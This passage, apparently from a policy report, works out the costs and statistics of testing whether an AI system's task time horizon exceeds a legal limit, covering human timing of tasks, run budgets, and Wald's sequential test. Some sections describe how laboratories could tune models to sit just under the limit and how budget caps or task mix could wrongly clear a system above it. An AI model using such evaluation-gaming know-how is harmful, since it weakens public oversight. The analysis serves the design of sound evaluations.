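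The table gives the timing cost for systems closer to the limit. The costs are this report's own calculations, not METR's, and use the task counts for a slope of 0.86.

| Ratio to the limit | Tasks | Two-hour limit | 16-hour limit | One-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | $126,000 | $1.0 million | $10.5 million |
| 1.5 | 200 | $360,000 | $2.9 million | $30 million |
| 1.25 | 670 | $1.2 million | $9.6 million | $101 million |
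| 1.1 | 3,700 | $6.7 million | $53 million | $556 million |

The cost is proportional to the length of the tasks and inversely proportional to the square of ln r, where r is the ratio of the time horizon to the limit. For a bank of 16-hour tasks, lowering r from 2 to 1.25 raises the cost almost as much as making every task a month long. With a slope of 0.6, every figure in the table roughly doubles.

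### When people fail

A 50% success rate is probably too optimistic for long tasks. Kwa and colleagues say that people often succeeded less than half the time on their longer tasks. The contractors' time horizon, measured the same way as an AI system's, was about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task.

They think this figure is artificially low, partly because a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing, or by giving up and moving on to a task with a better chance of a bonus. Other contractors seem to have lacked the right expertise or become bored.

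The 70-task bank for a 16-hour limit costs $1.0 million if half of attempts succeed and $2.0 million if only a quarter do. If half succeed and the people who fail stop halfway through, the cost falls to about $760,000.

An examiner needs completion times from successful attempts, and a low success rate can leave some tasks without any. If a quarter of attempts succeed, about a third of tasks will have no success after four attempts each. A larger completion bonus would persuade some people to keep working, but those who continued and still failed would cost more.

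### Writing the tasks and finding the people

The formula covers only the contractors' time, not the cost of writing the tasks. In the *Introduction* to its guide for task writers, METR offered $300 for every hour that a professional would need to complete the task. At that rate, writing a task costs a third as much as timing it. A 16-hour task, for example, costs $4,800 to write and $14,400 to time. Writing 70 tasks costs $42,000 if each takes two hours, $336,000 if each takes 16 hours and $3.5 million if each takes one month.

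METR's *Specification* suggests that people writing tasks for the bounty describe the computing environment, the instructions to the AI system, the steps of a solution, the time and cost for a human, and the scoring. METR then asked them to program the task, write tests for it, document it and have another person try it out, which could take a month for a one-month task.

One contributor said that a task that takes about 20 hours to complete took less than 20 hours to make. Most of the effort went into putting the task into METR's required format and into recruiting and managing a tester. METR had paid over $100,000 in bounties when it closed the scheme to new submissions in November 2024. At the standard rate, $100,000 buys about 21 tasks of 16 hours.

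METR's staff also spent several researcher-years collecting its human baselines, and the set is still incomplete. They had to recruit contractors, test their skills on a paid sample task and check their work. Contractors could use the internet but not language models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. Checking a 16-hour recording is tedious, and over a month of work it would be hard to make sure nobody had consulted an AI system on another computer.

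Long tasks also require more from each contractor. METR advertised for contractors who could work at least 16 hours by the end of January, enough for one attempt at a 16-hour task. A bank of 70 one-month tasks needs 420 attempts, each by a skilled engineer who is free for a month and willing to work without AI.

Such people may be getting harder to find. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up to its experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work.

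### Tasks that are out of date before they are finished

MirrorCode is the set of longer tasks that METR built with Epoch AI, and models could partly do them before the set was finished. In each task, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines of code, which Epoch AI estimated would take a human engineer weeks. If it would take 80 hours, three successful timings of this one task would cost about $72,000.

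Early success of this kind is a bigger problem for METR than for an examiner with a fixed limit. The examiner only needs to know whether a system is over the limit, and a system that passes most of a bank of 16-hour tasks is over a 16-hour limit.

MirrorCode's tasks may be much easier for AI systems than other tasks that take people equally long, because the original program gives an AI system exact behaviour to copy. A bank of such tasks could put a system's measured horizon over the limit even if its horizon on other software work were far below it.

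The examiner also needs the bank before the first system reaches the limit. If the best time horizons double every 89 days, they grow about eightfold in nine months. So if a 16-hour bank takes nine months to build, the examiner has to start when the best systems' time horizons are about two hours.

### One time per task instead of three

Timing each task fewer times saves money with the least loss of accuracy. A single human time is typically off by a factor of 2.2, but if the errors on different tasks are independent, they mostly cancel when the examiner averages over the bank. With one time for each of 70 tasks, the average length is typically off by a factor of only 1.10. Timing each task three times would reduce this to 1.06 but triple the cost.

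The examiner should choose tasks by an expert's estimate of how long they take, then time people on them and use the measured times as labels, even when they differ from the estimates. This avoids filling the bank with tasks whose labels are too long. If the measured times average 10 hours, the examiner can add tasks that the expert thinks are longer.

Timing only some of the tasks costs even less. The examiner can use those times to find out how long tasks estimated at 16 hours really take, and apply the result to the untimed tasks. The next table compares the options for a 16-hour limit, again with a 5% chance of clearing a system exactly at the limit.

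| Timing of the 70 tasks | Cost of timing | Typical error in average length | Chance of clearing an 8-hour system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three successful times each | $1.0 million | factor of 1.06 | 79% |
| One successful time each | $336,000 | factor of 1.10 | 76% |
| One successful time on 30 tasks, none on the rest | $144,000 | factor of 1.23 | 64% |

These are also original calculations. The last row assumes that tasks with the same estimated length typically differ in true length by a factor of 2.3. That factor follows from METR's figures on the accuracy of estimates if the available tasks vary in length by a factor of four either way.

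Timing each task once instead of three times saves about $670,000 and lowers power by three percentage points. For the strict test, the saving would be better spent on more tasks. However, a laboratory could more easily dispute an official length that depended on one contractor, and staff would have no second time to compare with a suspicious one.

None of these options protects against an error that all the human times share.

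### Fixing the time and measuring the score

People cannot fail the RE-Bench machine-learning problems, because METR gave each person eight hours and asked for the highest score they could reach. METR counts every task as eight hours long and uses the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for AI systems.

An examiner could do the same with 16 hours. Having three people attempt each of 70 tasks would take 3,360 hours and cost $504,000. This is half the cost of collecting three successful times for each task, because every attempt helps to set the pass mark. The examiner also would not need to find tasks that take 16 hours.

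This works only for tasks that can be scored on a scale, such as making a program faster. Many tasks, like finding a particular bug, have no useful partial score. A bank of optimisation problems would also favour systems that are good at optimisation, as Opus 4.6 seems to be. The human scores must also come from people working under the conditions named in the law. METR let people use AI tools on RE-Bench, so its pass marks may be too high for unaided humans.

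### Expert estimates

Asking an expert to estimate how long a task would take costs far less than timing people as they do it. If an expert spent two hours estimating each of 70 tasks, the estimates would cost $21,000 at $150 an hour. METR based its estimates in the 2025 paper on informal trial runs and the times for similar tasks.

Averaged over 70 tasks, the independent part of the experts' error would shrink to a factor of about 1.13. A bigger concern is that the experts might all be wrong in the same direction, or wrong by different amounts at different task lengths.

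The task lengths in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, are annotators' estimates. Kwa and colleagues found that the annotators underestimated how long METR's contractors would take, especially on the easiest repairs. The annotators were picturing an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, while the contractors started without that familiarity. Using these estimates, the time horizons of 2024 models doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that part of the difference arises because the estimates were further off for the easiest repairs.

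An examiner can find and correct such errors by timing people on a sample of the tasks. The sample has to include tasks as long as the limit, because a correction that works at one hour may not work at 16 hours. METR's five measured long tasks are too few to check estimates at 16 hours with any precision.

### AI judges

An AI system can also estimate how long a task would take a person. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used language models' estimates to calculate time horizons on a set of machine-learning problems. A single curve fitted the results from June 2023 to February 2026 well, which means the estimates were fairly consistent, but they could all be too long or too short.

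The estimates were for a median AI researcher working without AI help. *WeirdML Time Horizons* warns that its horizons are not directly comparable with METR's, which are based on work by experienced contractors, some of whom could use AI.

METR staff are working on AI judges calibrated on tasks with known human times. Few long tasks have measured times, which limits this method just as it limits expert estimates. If one AI judge were used for the whole bank, any habitual error would also affect all 70 tasks, a risk that a panel of experts reduces.

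AI judges would be most useful for sorting candidate tasks by length. A judge could pick out the likely 16-hour tasks from thousands for almost nothing, and the examiner could then pay people to attempt only those.

### Records of real work

People have already done many 16-hour and one-month tasks in their jobs, and the examiner could try to find out how long they took. METR did this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder.

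An examiner could turn that into a 16-hour task by asking a system to make the program 1% faster. METR estimated the total human effort at about $250,000, or roughly 1,700 hours at $150 an hour. Interviews are a very cheap way to estimate how long so much work takes.

This estimate is much less reliable than timing people directly, though, and METR calls it very uncertain. Two people had to remember how they had spent their time over many months, and most of it had gone into ideas that didn't work, which a record of the finished code would not show. The 16 hours are also an average over the whole contest, and a 1% gain may take much longer now that the easy improvements are gone.

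Company records would mostly give the times of people who already know the code. In one of METR's own software repairs, the maintainer needed five minutes and an outside contractor needed 81 minutes. Tasks listed at the same length would therefore be much harder in a bank built from company records than in one built from contractors' times.

AI has also made recent records harder to use. METR's 2026 progress report says that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer shows how much human work it took. METR has been exploring whether transcripts of these sessions could show how much time AI saves. Older records don't have this problem, but if the finished work is public, AI systems may have seen the solution in training.

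## Public models near 27 hours: what the runs cost and how long a result stays current

Starting a 16-hour task bank today would already be too late for the strongest public models. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that these models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with METR's long-run figure in January of 196 days (about 6.4 months).

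A system with a 27-hour time horizon is at 1.7 times a 16-hour limit. Showing that it is over the limit with 80% power, and a 5% chance of restricting a system exactly at the limit, takes about 120 independent 16-hour tasks if the slope is 0.86, or 250 if it is 0.6. Running the system on these tasks adds to the cost of obtaining them, and the cost of the runs recurs with every new model.

### What the 27 hours rest on

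METR's previous suite had tasks of up to 30 hours. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Some news coverage, such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), repeated a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. With a slope of 0.86, a system with a 27-hour horizon passes about 42% of 40-hour tasks, so "can finish" may mean succeeding less than half the time.

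Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. As on the previous suite, tasks with long estimates probably take less time than estimated. If the estimates are as inaccurate as METR's earlier ones and task lengths again vary by a factor of four either way, a task estimated at 27 hours typically takes about 17 hours when the available tasks centre on eight hours, and about 10 or 11 when they centre on two. Unless this is corrected for, a system measured at 27 hours could be on either side of a 16-hour limit.

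The estimate is also subject to chance error. If the new suite measured this system as precisely as the previous one measured Claude Opus 4.5, the standard error would be 0.37 and the 95% interval would run from 13 to 56 hours. For the interval to exclude 16 hours, the standard error would have to be below about 0.27.

The two suites may also give different time horizons for the same ability. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on the previous suite. Six months of growth at the new rate would raise 16 hours to about 51, but the highest public reading in November was 27. Chance could explain part of the gap, and so could the fact that Mythos Preview was not on general release.

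### What has become harder to measure

Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Once most systems clear the human pass mark on a task, it is little help in telling them apart. The examiner can then write longer tasks or move to work that needs more judgement, which a program can't score.

METR tested models on some work of the second kind. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz called this kind of work "much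 harder to study, and especially to quantify".

An examiner could test only checkable work and leave out judgement, but we would then learn little from the ruling about how the system does on other work. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used internal data published by two laboratories to estimate 80% horizons on real work. According to Faisal, he got about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. With a slope of 0.86, the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, or about 45 minutes for Google and 80 for OpenAI. If a law defined its 16-hour limit by the tasks that laboratory employees give to AI systems, these systems would be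 far below it, although the strongest public models are above it on METR's tasks.

### What one run costs

Published costs for a single run in 2026 differ by a factor of several hundred. The testing company Artificial Analysis spent an average of $26.54 per task on Claude Fable 5.2 (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). The average run took 45 minutes. These tasks come from nine benchmarks, and many would probably take a person much less than 16 hours.

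At the high end, METR allowed up to $10,000 per run when it compared AI spending with human spending on the NanoGPT speedrun. That covered computing power for the experiments as well as the model itself. Most software tasks don't involve training a language model repeatedly, so $10,000 is a high example. The geometric mean of the low and high figures is about $515, and $500 is a reasonable guess for planning a 16-hour task, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

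The cost of a run depends on how many steps the system takes and how much text it reads at each step. An AI agent usually works in a loop in which the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, and the model rereads the whole transcript before writing the next command. The transcript grows at every step, so the total text the model reads grows with the square of the number of steps.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives Fable 5.2's prices as $8 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $40 per million written. Suppose that at each step the model writes 1,000 tokens and the tools return another 1,000, and that text the model has already read costs a tenth of the normal price. The cost of k steps is then

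cost = $0.056 × k + $0.0008 × k(k − 1)

The first term is the cost of new text, and the second is the cost of rereading the transcript. An agent can reduce the second by periodically replacing the transcript with a short summary.

| Steps | Cost with the full transcript | Cost with a summary every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $14 | $14 |
| 200 | $43 | $27 |
| 400 | $150 | $54 |

If a task that takes people twice as long needs twice as many steps, doubling its length multiplies the cost of a run by between two and about three and a half. A $500 budget pays for about 750 steps when the model works from the full transcript and about 3,700 when it works from summaries, but summaries can omit information the model needs later.

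### Cutting the budget

An examiner who is short of money could stop each run sooner. But runs cut off before they finish count as failures, which lowers the measured time horizon. This is dangerous when testing against a legal limit, because a system above the limit could measure below it.

The strict test uses 71 tasks that are each 16 hours long, and it clears a system that passes 28 or fewer. A system whose true horizon is exactly 16 hours passes half of these tasks if it has enough budget. The table uses a slope of 0.86 and shows what happens when the cap stops some of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

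| Successful runs lost to the cap | Pass rate | Measured horizon | Chance of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 16 hours | 5% |
| One in ten | 45% | 12.7 hours | about 20% |
| One in five | 40% | 10 hours | about 50% |
| One in three | 33% | 7.1 hours | about 89% |

Losing one success in five raises the risk of false clearance from 5% to about 50%. Adding tasks would not help, because the lost successes bias the result.

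METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens. An examiner should do the same and look at the failed runs that used up the token budget. If the model was still making progress in many of them, the budget was too small.

The same cap can also be ample for one model but too low for another. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis benchmarks, almost four times the median for competing systems. A token limit based on a typical model could stop Fable 5.2 partway through tasks it would have finished. A dollar limit avoids this problem, but it buys more tokens whenever a laboratory cuts its prices, as Anthropic did with this model.

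A system might always solve a few more tasks with more money, so there is no natural point to stop spending. One option is to cap each run at what a person's attempt would cost, which is $2,400 for 16 hours at $150 an hour. At Fable 5.2's prices, $2,400 buys 60 million output tokens if the model reads nothing. Seventy runs would then cost at most $168,000.

METR's speedrun study shows that the choice of spending cap affects the result of a run as well as its cost. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5% on budgets of up to $10,000. A system might therefore fail a task that takes people 16 hours if its budget is $2,400, but pass if its budget is $10,000. A statute that sets a time horizon but no budget leaves the choice of budget to the examiner.

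### The run bill and the human bill

At the rates METR has paid, writing a task and timing three people's successful attempts at it costs about $1,200 per hour of task length. The next table compares this with the cost of one AI run, starting from the guess of $500 for a 16-hour task.

| Task length | Writing and timing the task | One run, if cost grows in proportion to length | One run, if cost grows with the square of length |
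|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $2,400 | $63 | $8 |
| 16 hours | $19,200 | $500 | $500 |
| One month | $200,000 | $5,200 | $54,000 |

The people cost more than the runs in every row. But the examiner pays them only once, as long as the tasks stay secret, and pays for runs each time a laboratory submits a system.

| Cost per run | 70 tasks, one run each | 70 tasks, six runs each | 1,000 runs, as in a METR evaluation |
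|---|---|---|---|
| $27 | $1,900 | $11,000 | $27,000 |
| $500 | $35,000 | $210,000 | $500,000 |
| $10,000 | $700,000 | $4.2 million | $10 million |

Writing and timing a bank of 70 tasks of 16 hours each costs about $1.34 million. With one run per task at $500 per run, testing 38 systems costs about the same. At $10,000 per run, testing two systems costs slightly more ($1.4 million).

The best number of repeat runs also depends on the price of a run. If each new 16-hour task could be used in only one evaluation, the earlier formula would give about four runs per task when a run costs $500 and one when it costs $10,000.

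### A week or two for each system

An evaluation also takes staff time, and METR's process lasts at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs can all go at once and should in theory finish in about a day, but staff have to restart runs when the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Language models and keyword searches then flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several people review the flagged ones before anyone calculates a horizon.

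Three people working full time for two weeks at $150 an hour would cost $36,000, about the same as 70 runs at $500 each. Cheaper models would therefore reduce the total by half at most.

Faster models would not save much time either. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 runs 2.5 times as fast for double the price. If a system works four times as fast as a person, a 16-hour task takes it four hours, and paying double would save two and a half hours out of a week or more. On a one-month task it would save about a day. Reviewing longer transcripts may well slow the staff down by more than that.

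At the current rate, the best available time horizon grows by about 9% in two weeks. The ruling on the tested model remains as accurate as it was, because that model doesn't change in that time, but any conclusion about its successors goes out of date. After about six weeks, the typical advance at the frontier is as large as the strict test's standard error of 0.28.

### Passing the limit

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier needs 7.2 months to go from half of any limit to twice that limit. The time it spends within a ratio r of the limit, counting both sides, is

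time = 2 × log₂(r) × doubling time

| Ratio to the limit | Time within this ratio, doubling every 3.6 months | Time within this ratio, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 months | 12.9 months |
| 1.5 | 4.2 months | 7.5 months |
| 1.25 | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 1.1 | 1 month | 1.8 months |

Faster progress makes the examiner's job easier in one respect, because the frontier spends less time close to the limit, where a test needs the most tasks.

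The time horizons of a single developer's models rise in jumps. By Cotra's rough figures, Anthropic's went from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months later. If the limit had been eight hours, Opus 4.5 would have been below it and Opus 4.6 above it, each by a factor of about 1.5, and Anthropic would never have had a model closer to the limit.

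If every release multiplies the horizon by 2.25, as this one seems to have done, and the limit falls at a random point on the logarithmic scale, the developer has a 55% chance of releasing a model whose horizon is within a factor of 1.25 of the limit, and a 24% chance of releasing one within a factor of 1.1. With four or five developers at the frontier, the examiner would probably face at least one close case. That case would soon matter much less, because the same developer's next model would be clearly over the limit.

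### Staying below it

A laboratory that builds models to stay under the limit removes this relief, because each new model may have the same time horizon as the last.

Such models would probably sell. Mowshowitz thinks that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. Buyers who don't need the longest tasks done will still pay for a cheaper, faster model, and a laboratory can improve price and speed for years without raising the time horizon.

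Suppose the laboratory gets one try, and a model's value is proportional to its horizon if the examiner clears it and zero otherwise. Aiming for a longer horizon makes the model more valuable but less likely to be cleared. The table gives the horizon the laboratory would aim for to maximize expected value, given a 16-hour limit and a slope of 0.86.

| Test | Best horizon to aim for | Chance of clearance there |
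|---|---|---|
| Strict, 70 tasks | about 7.6 hours | 85% |
| Strict, 200 tasks | about 9.7 hours | 92% |
| Strict, 670 tasks | about 11.8 hours | 96% |
| Strict, 3,700 tasks | about 13.8 hours | 99% |
| Loose, 31 tasks | about 12 hours | 75% |

Under the 70-task strict test, a 16-hour limit works much like a limit of seven or eight hours. Adding tasks would let laboratories' systems get closer to 16 hours and still pass, which gives laboratories a reason to help pay for the tasks. A right to retest would also let their systems get closer to the limit.

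The loose test brings them to about 12 hours with only 31 tasks, but at a risk to the public. Laboratories can't choose a model's horizon exactly, so one that aims for 12 hours might produce an 18-hour system. The loose test would clear that system 39% of the time, compared with about 2% for the strict 70-task test.

If a laboratory released a model every two and a half months and kept each one within 10% of the limit, the examiner would need to run the 3,700-task test about five times a year. Waiting for the next model would not make the decision cheaper.

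## A test built for a 16-hour limit: tasks at the limit, early stopping and a stricter success rate

An examiner who faces close cases several times a year needs a cheaper test. Unlike METR's suite, a legal test only has to show whether a system's horizon is below 16 hours. The examiner can therefore use only tasks of about 16 hours and stop as soon as the result is clear. If legislators define the limit at an 80% success rate, the examiner can use much shorter tasks.

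### Only tasks of about 16 hours

The simplest version of the strict test runs a system once on each of 71 tasks, drawn at random from a bank of 16-hour tasks, and clears the system if it passes 28 or fewer. A suite with METR's mix of task lengths would need about 400 tasks to do as well.

This test doesn't require fitting a curve to the results, so failures on one-minute tasks can't lengthen the measured horizon, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks don't all have to take exactly 16 hours. With a slope of 0.86, a task of 11 or 23 hours gives 98% as much information as a 16-hour task. A system at the limit still passes about half of the tasks if their lengths balance around 16 hours.

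The idea comes from toxicology. In 1927 the British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan proposed measuring the strength of a poison by the dose that kills half the animals that receive it. A time horizon is the same kind of quantity, with task length in place of dose. Statisticians later worked out that, if the response follows a logistic curve, the best way to estimate this median dose is to give it to every animal. The experimenter doesn't know the median dose in advance, but the examiner does know which task length matters, because the statute specifies it.

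Estimating the slope as well as the horizon would take much more human work. In animal dose tests, the standard design for estimating both gives half the animals a dose that affects 18% of them and the other half a dose that affects 82%. For a system with a 16-hour horizon, the equivalent is to make half the tasks about 2.7 hours long and half about 96 hours. To estimate the horizon as precisely as before, the examiner would need 1.7 times as many tasks, with an average length of 49 hours. That is more than five times as many hours of human work.

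When the median is unknown, experimenters can search for it with the up-and-down method, which Dixon and Mood described in 1948 for testing explosives. In that test, experimenters drop a weight on a sample, then lower the height for the next sample if the first explodes and raise it if it doesn't. An examiner could start an AI system on a two-hour task, double the length after each pass and halve it after each failure. A system with a 10-hour horizon might pass tasks of two, four and eight hours, fail at 16, pass at eight and fail at 16 again, so the task lengths would soon cluster around its horizon.

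This is a good way to estimate how strong an unfamiliar system is, and a few short tasks might show that a weak system doesn't need the full test. It is wasteful near the limit, because it uses tasks of other lengths and the examiner needs a curve to combine the results.

### What the count depends on

The result of a test with tasks of only one length depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. For example, AI systems do much worse on computer-use tasks. METR suspects that poor tools are the cause, because OSWorld, the paper introducing one benchmark of such tasks, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

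Suppose a system passes 55% of ordinary 16-hour software tasks and none of those that require clicking through a visual interface. If the task bank has no visual tasks, the system's measured horizon is 20 hours. If a tenth of the tasks are visual, the system passes 49.5% of the 16-hour tasks, and its measured horizon falls to just under 16 hours. If a fifth are visual, it falls to 12 hours. The share of visual tasks could therefore determine whether the system is ruled above or below the limit, so a regulation would have to specify that share.

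Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment, novelty or limited resources. At a given length, AI systems did worse on the messier tasks. Tidy tasks are easier to score automatically, so a task bank will tend to have too many of them and give horizons that are too long for ordinary work.

Accurately timing how long the tasks take people matters just as much. If the tasks labelled as 16 hours long really take 12, the test enforces a 12-hour limit, and it has no tasks of other lengths to reveal the mistake. Some of the money saved by using fewer tasks should go into timing them properly.

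### Stopping early

An examiner who plans to run 71 tasks may see 20 failures in the first 22, with 49 still to run. The examiner can use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to decide when it is safe to stop. Wald developed the test during the Second World War for work such as inspecting munitions.

The loose test, which allows a 5% error rate for systems at half and at twice the limit, is the easiest example to follow. With a slope of 0.86, an eight-hour system passes 35.5% of 16-hour tasks and a 32-hour system passes 64.5%. A failure is therefore 0.645/0.355, or 1.815, times as likely if the horizon is eight hours as if it is 32. A pass shifts the odds by the same factor toward 32 hours.

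Wald's rule is to stop once the odds reach 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Each result shifts the odds by a factor of 1.815, so a margin of five results brings them to 19.7 to 1, and the examiner only has to count. The test ends when failures outnumber passes by five, which clears the system, or when passes outnumber failures by five, which restricts it.

Here is how a test might go, if both horizons seemed equally likely beforehand.

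| Task | Result | Lead of failures over passes | Odds of 8 hours against 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 2 | Fail | 2 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 3 | Pass | 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 4 | Fail | 2 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 5 | Fail | 3 | 6.0 to 1 |
| 6 | Pass | 2 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 7 | Fail | 3 | 6.0 to 1 |
| 8 | Fail | 4 | 10.9 to 1 |
| 9 | Fail | 5 | 19.7 to 1 |

The examiner clears the system after nine tasks. The fixed version of this test always takes 31.

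The lead moves up or down by one at each step, so the error rate and the average length have exact formulas. If p is the pass rate and q is the failure rate, an eight-hour system is wrongly restricted with probability

1/(1 + (q/p)⁵) = 1/20.7 = 4.8%

On average its lead at the end is 5 × (0.952 − 0.048) = 4.52, and the lead grows by q − p = 0.29 per task. The test therefore takes 4.52/0.29, or about 15.6 tasks on average. For a system exactly at the limit, the average is 5² = 25. (Wald's own approximation, which ignores the fact that the lead must be a whole number, gives about 15 and 24.)

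| True horizon | Chance of clearance | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 4 hours | 99.7% | 9 |
| 8 hours | 95% | 16 |
| 12 hours | 78% | 22 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 25 |
| 20 hours | 28% | 23 |
| 32 hours | 5% | 16 |
| 64 hours | 0.3% | 9 |

The chances of clearance are almost the same as with 31 tasks every time, so early stopping doesn't weaken the public's protection here. It also saves more tasks when the law requires a lower error rate. For a 1% error rate on systems with time horizons of half or twice the limit, the lead has to reach eight, and the test averages 27 tasks instead of a fixed 61.

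These are averages, and some tests take more tasks. When a system is exactly at the limit, the test has a 26% chance of needing more than 31 tasks and about a 1% chance of needing more than 100. The examiner can cap the test at 61 tasks and then rule by the majority, which keeps the error rates at 5% for systems at half or twice the limit. A cap of 31 tasks raises those rates to 6.5%.

The examiner must choose the lead before the test begins. Stopping at a lead of two because the result already looks convincing would give the wrong ruling for 23% of eight-hour systems. The lead needed also depends on the slope. If the true slope is 0.6, a lead of five gives the wrong ruling 11% of the time for systems at half or twice the limit. A lead of seven brings this back to about 5%. The test then averages 31 tasks for those systems and 49 for a system at the limit, compared with 63 for a test of fixed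 length.

### The strict version

The strict test sets its error rates at the limit and at half the limit, so Wald's method compares pass rates of 50% and 35.5%. The examiner can add three points for each failure and subtract four for each pass. The examiner then clears the system at 33 points or more and restricts it at minus 18 or less.

An eight-hour system then needs about 47 tasks on average, a system at the limit about 33, and a 32-hour system about 13. Systems with horizons of around 11 hours need the most, an average of 54, which is still below the 71 tasks in the fixed-length test. The strict test saves fewer tasks on the systems it clears, because clearing a system takes a lot of evidence.

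### What early stopping saves in money

Early stopping shortens each test, but the examiner still needs a task bank big enough for the longest one. The loose test is capped at 61 tasks, so its bank has to be about twice as large as the fixed version's, even though most tests will use a quarter of it.

How much money early stopping saves depends on whether the tasks can be reused. For a system with an eight-hour time horizon, the loose test uses about 15 fewer tasks than the fixed version. If the tasks stay secret and can be reused, this saves about 15 runs, or $7,500 at $500 each. If every task has to be replaced after one use in case it leaks, and each replacement costs about $19,200 to write and time, the saving is nearly $300,000.

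The test also takes longer if the system does one task at a time. A system that works four times as fast as a person needs about two and a half days to do 16 tasks in a row. Running the tasks in batches of five and checking the lead after each batch cuts this to about 16 hours, but uses four more tasks on average. Staff also have to check each batch for cheating before they count it, since a pass that turns out to be cheating changes the lead.

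The examiner should put the tasks in random order and take only one from each task family. If the first five came from the same family, a single weakness could be enough to clear the system.

### Adaptive tests of language models

Other researchers have made tests of language models much shorter by choosing each question based on the answers so far, as some school exams do. A statistical model estimates how hard each question is from the results of many earlier language models. The test then skips questions that are clearly too easy or too hard for the model being tested.

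*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann et al., 2025) found that this method gave more valid and less variable results on the multiple-choice test MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li et al., 2025) cut the number of questions by 90%. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with about 5,600 questions, it needed only 42.

An examiner testing against a 16-hour limit shouldn't expect savings like these. Most of them come from dropping uninformative questions, and the examiner has already done that by leaving out short tasks. The rest would come from knowing which 16-hour tasks are hard. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Running 26 systems on 70 tasks of 16 hours would cost about $910,000 at $500 a run. Most of the older systems would also fail nearly every task, so their results would be little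 help in telling harder tasks from easier ones.

Choosing tasks by difficulty would also change what the test measures. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI systems. If the law's limit refers to 16-hour tasks in general, a 50% pass rate marks the limit only when the tasks are a fair sample of them. An examiner who picked tasks of middling difficulty would have to use a fitted model to convert the result back into hours, and people could again dispute which curve to fit.

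Wald's rule does not require earlier results or estimates of difficulty, so it can be used on long tasks without these problems. Some software for planning evaluations does not include it. Chandrahas's evalci, for example, calculates a fixed number of questions in advance.

### A limit at an 80% success rate

Legislators could also make the test cheaper by writing the limit as an 80% horizon. With a slope of 0.86, a system with a 16-hour time horizon succeeds on 80% of 3.2-hour tasks. The examiner would draw tasks of that length and check whether the system passes fewer than 80% of them.

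Each task then gives less information, because the information in an attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at an 80% success rate and 0.25 at 50%. For systems close to the limit, the test needs about 1.6 times as many tasks (0.25/0.16). But the tasks are a fifth as long, so the total human time falls to about a third.

The strict test at a ratio of 2 does slightly better than that. A system at half the limit passes 69% of the 3.2-hour tasks, because the success rate falls faster as it drops below 80%. Ninety tasks are enough, and a system is cleared if it passes 65 or fewer.

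| Limit | Tasks, if the number is fixed | Average with early stopping, for a system at half the limit | Combined length of the fixed test in human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success at 16 hours | 71 | about 47 | 1,136 hours |
| 80% success at 3.2 hours | 90 | about 60 | 288 hours |

Timing people on the 90 shorter tasks would cost about $260,000, compared with $1.0 million for the 71 longer ones. The shorter tasks might cost less than that, since people complete them more often.

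The lengths of shorter tasks are also easier to estimate accurately. When the available tasks centre on two hours, a task that an expert estimates at 16 hours typically takes 7.5 hours, while one estimated at 3.2 hours typically takes 2.7, because 3.2 hours is much closer to the centre.

### Not quite the same limit

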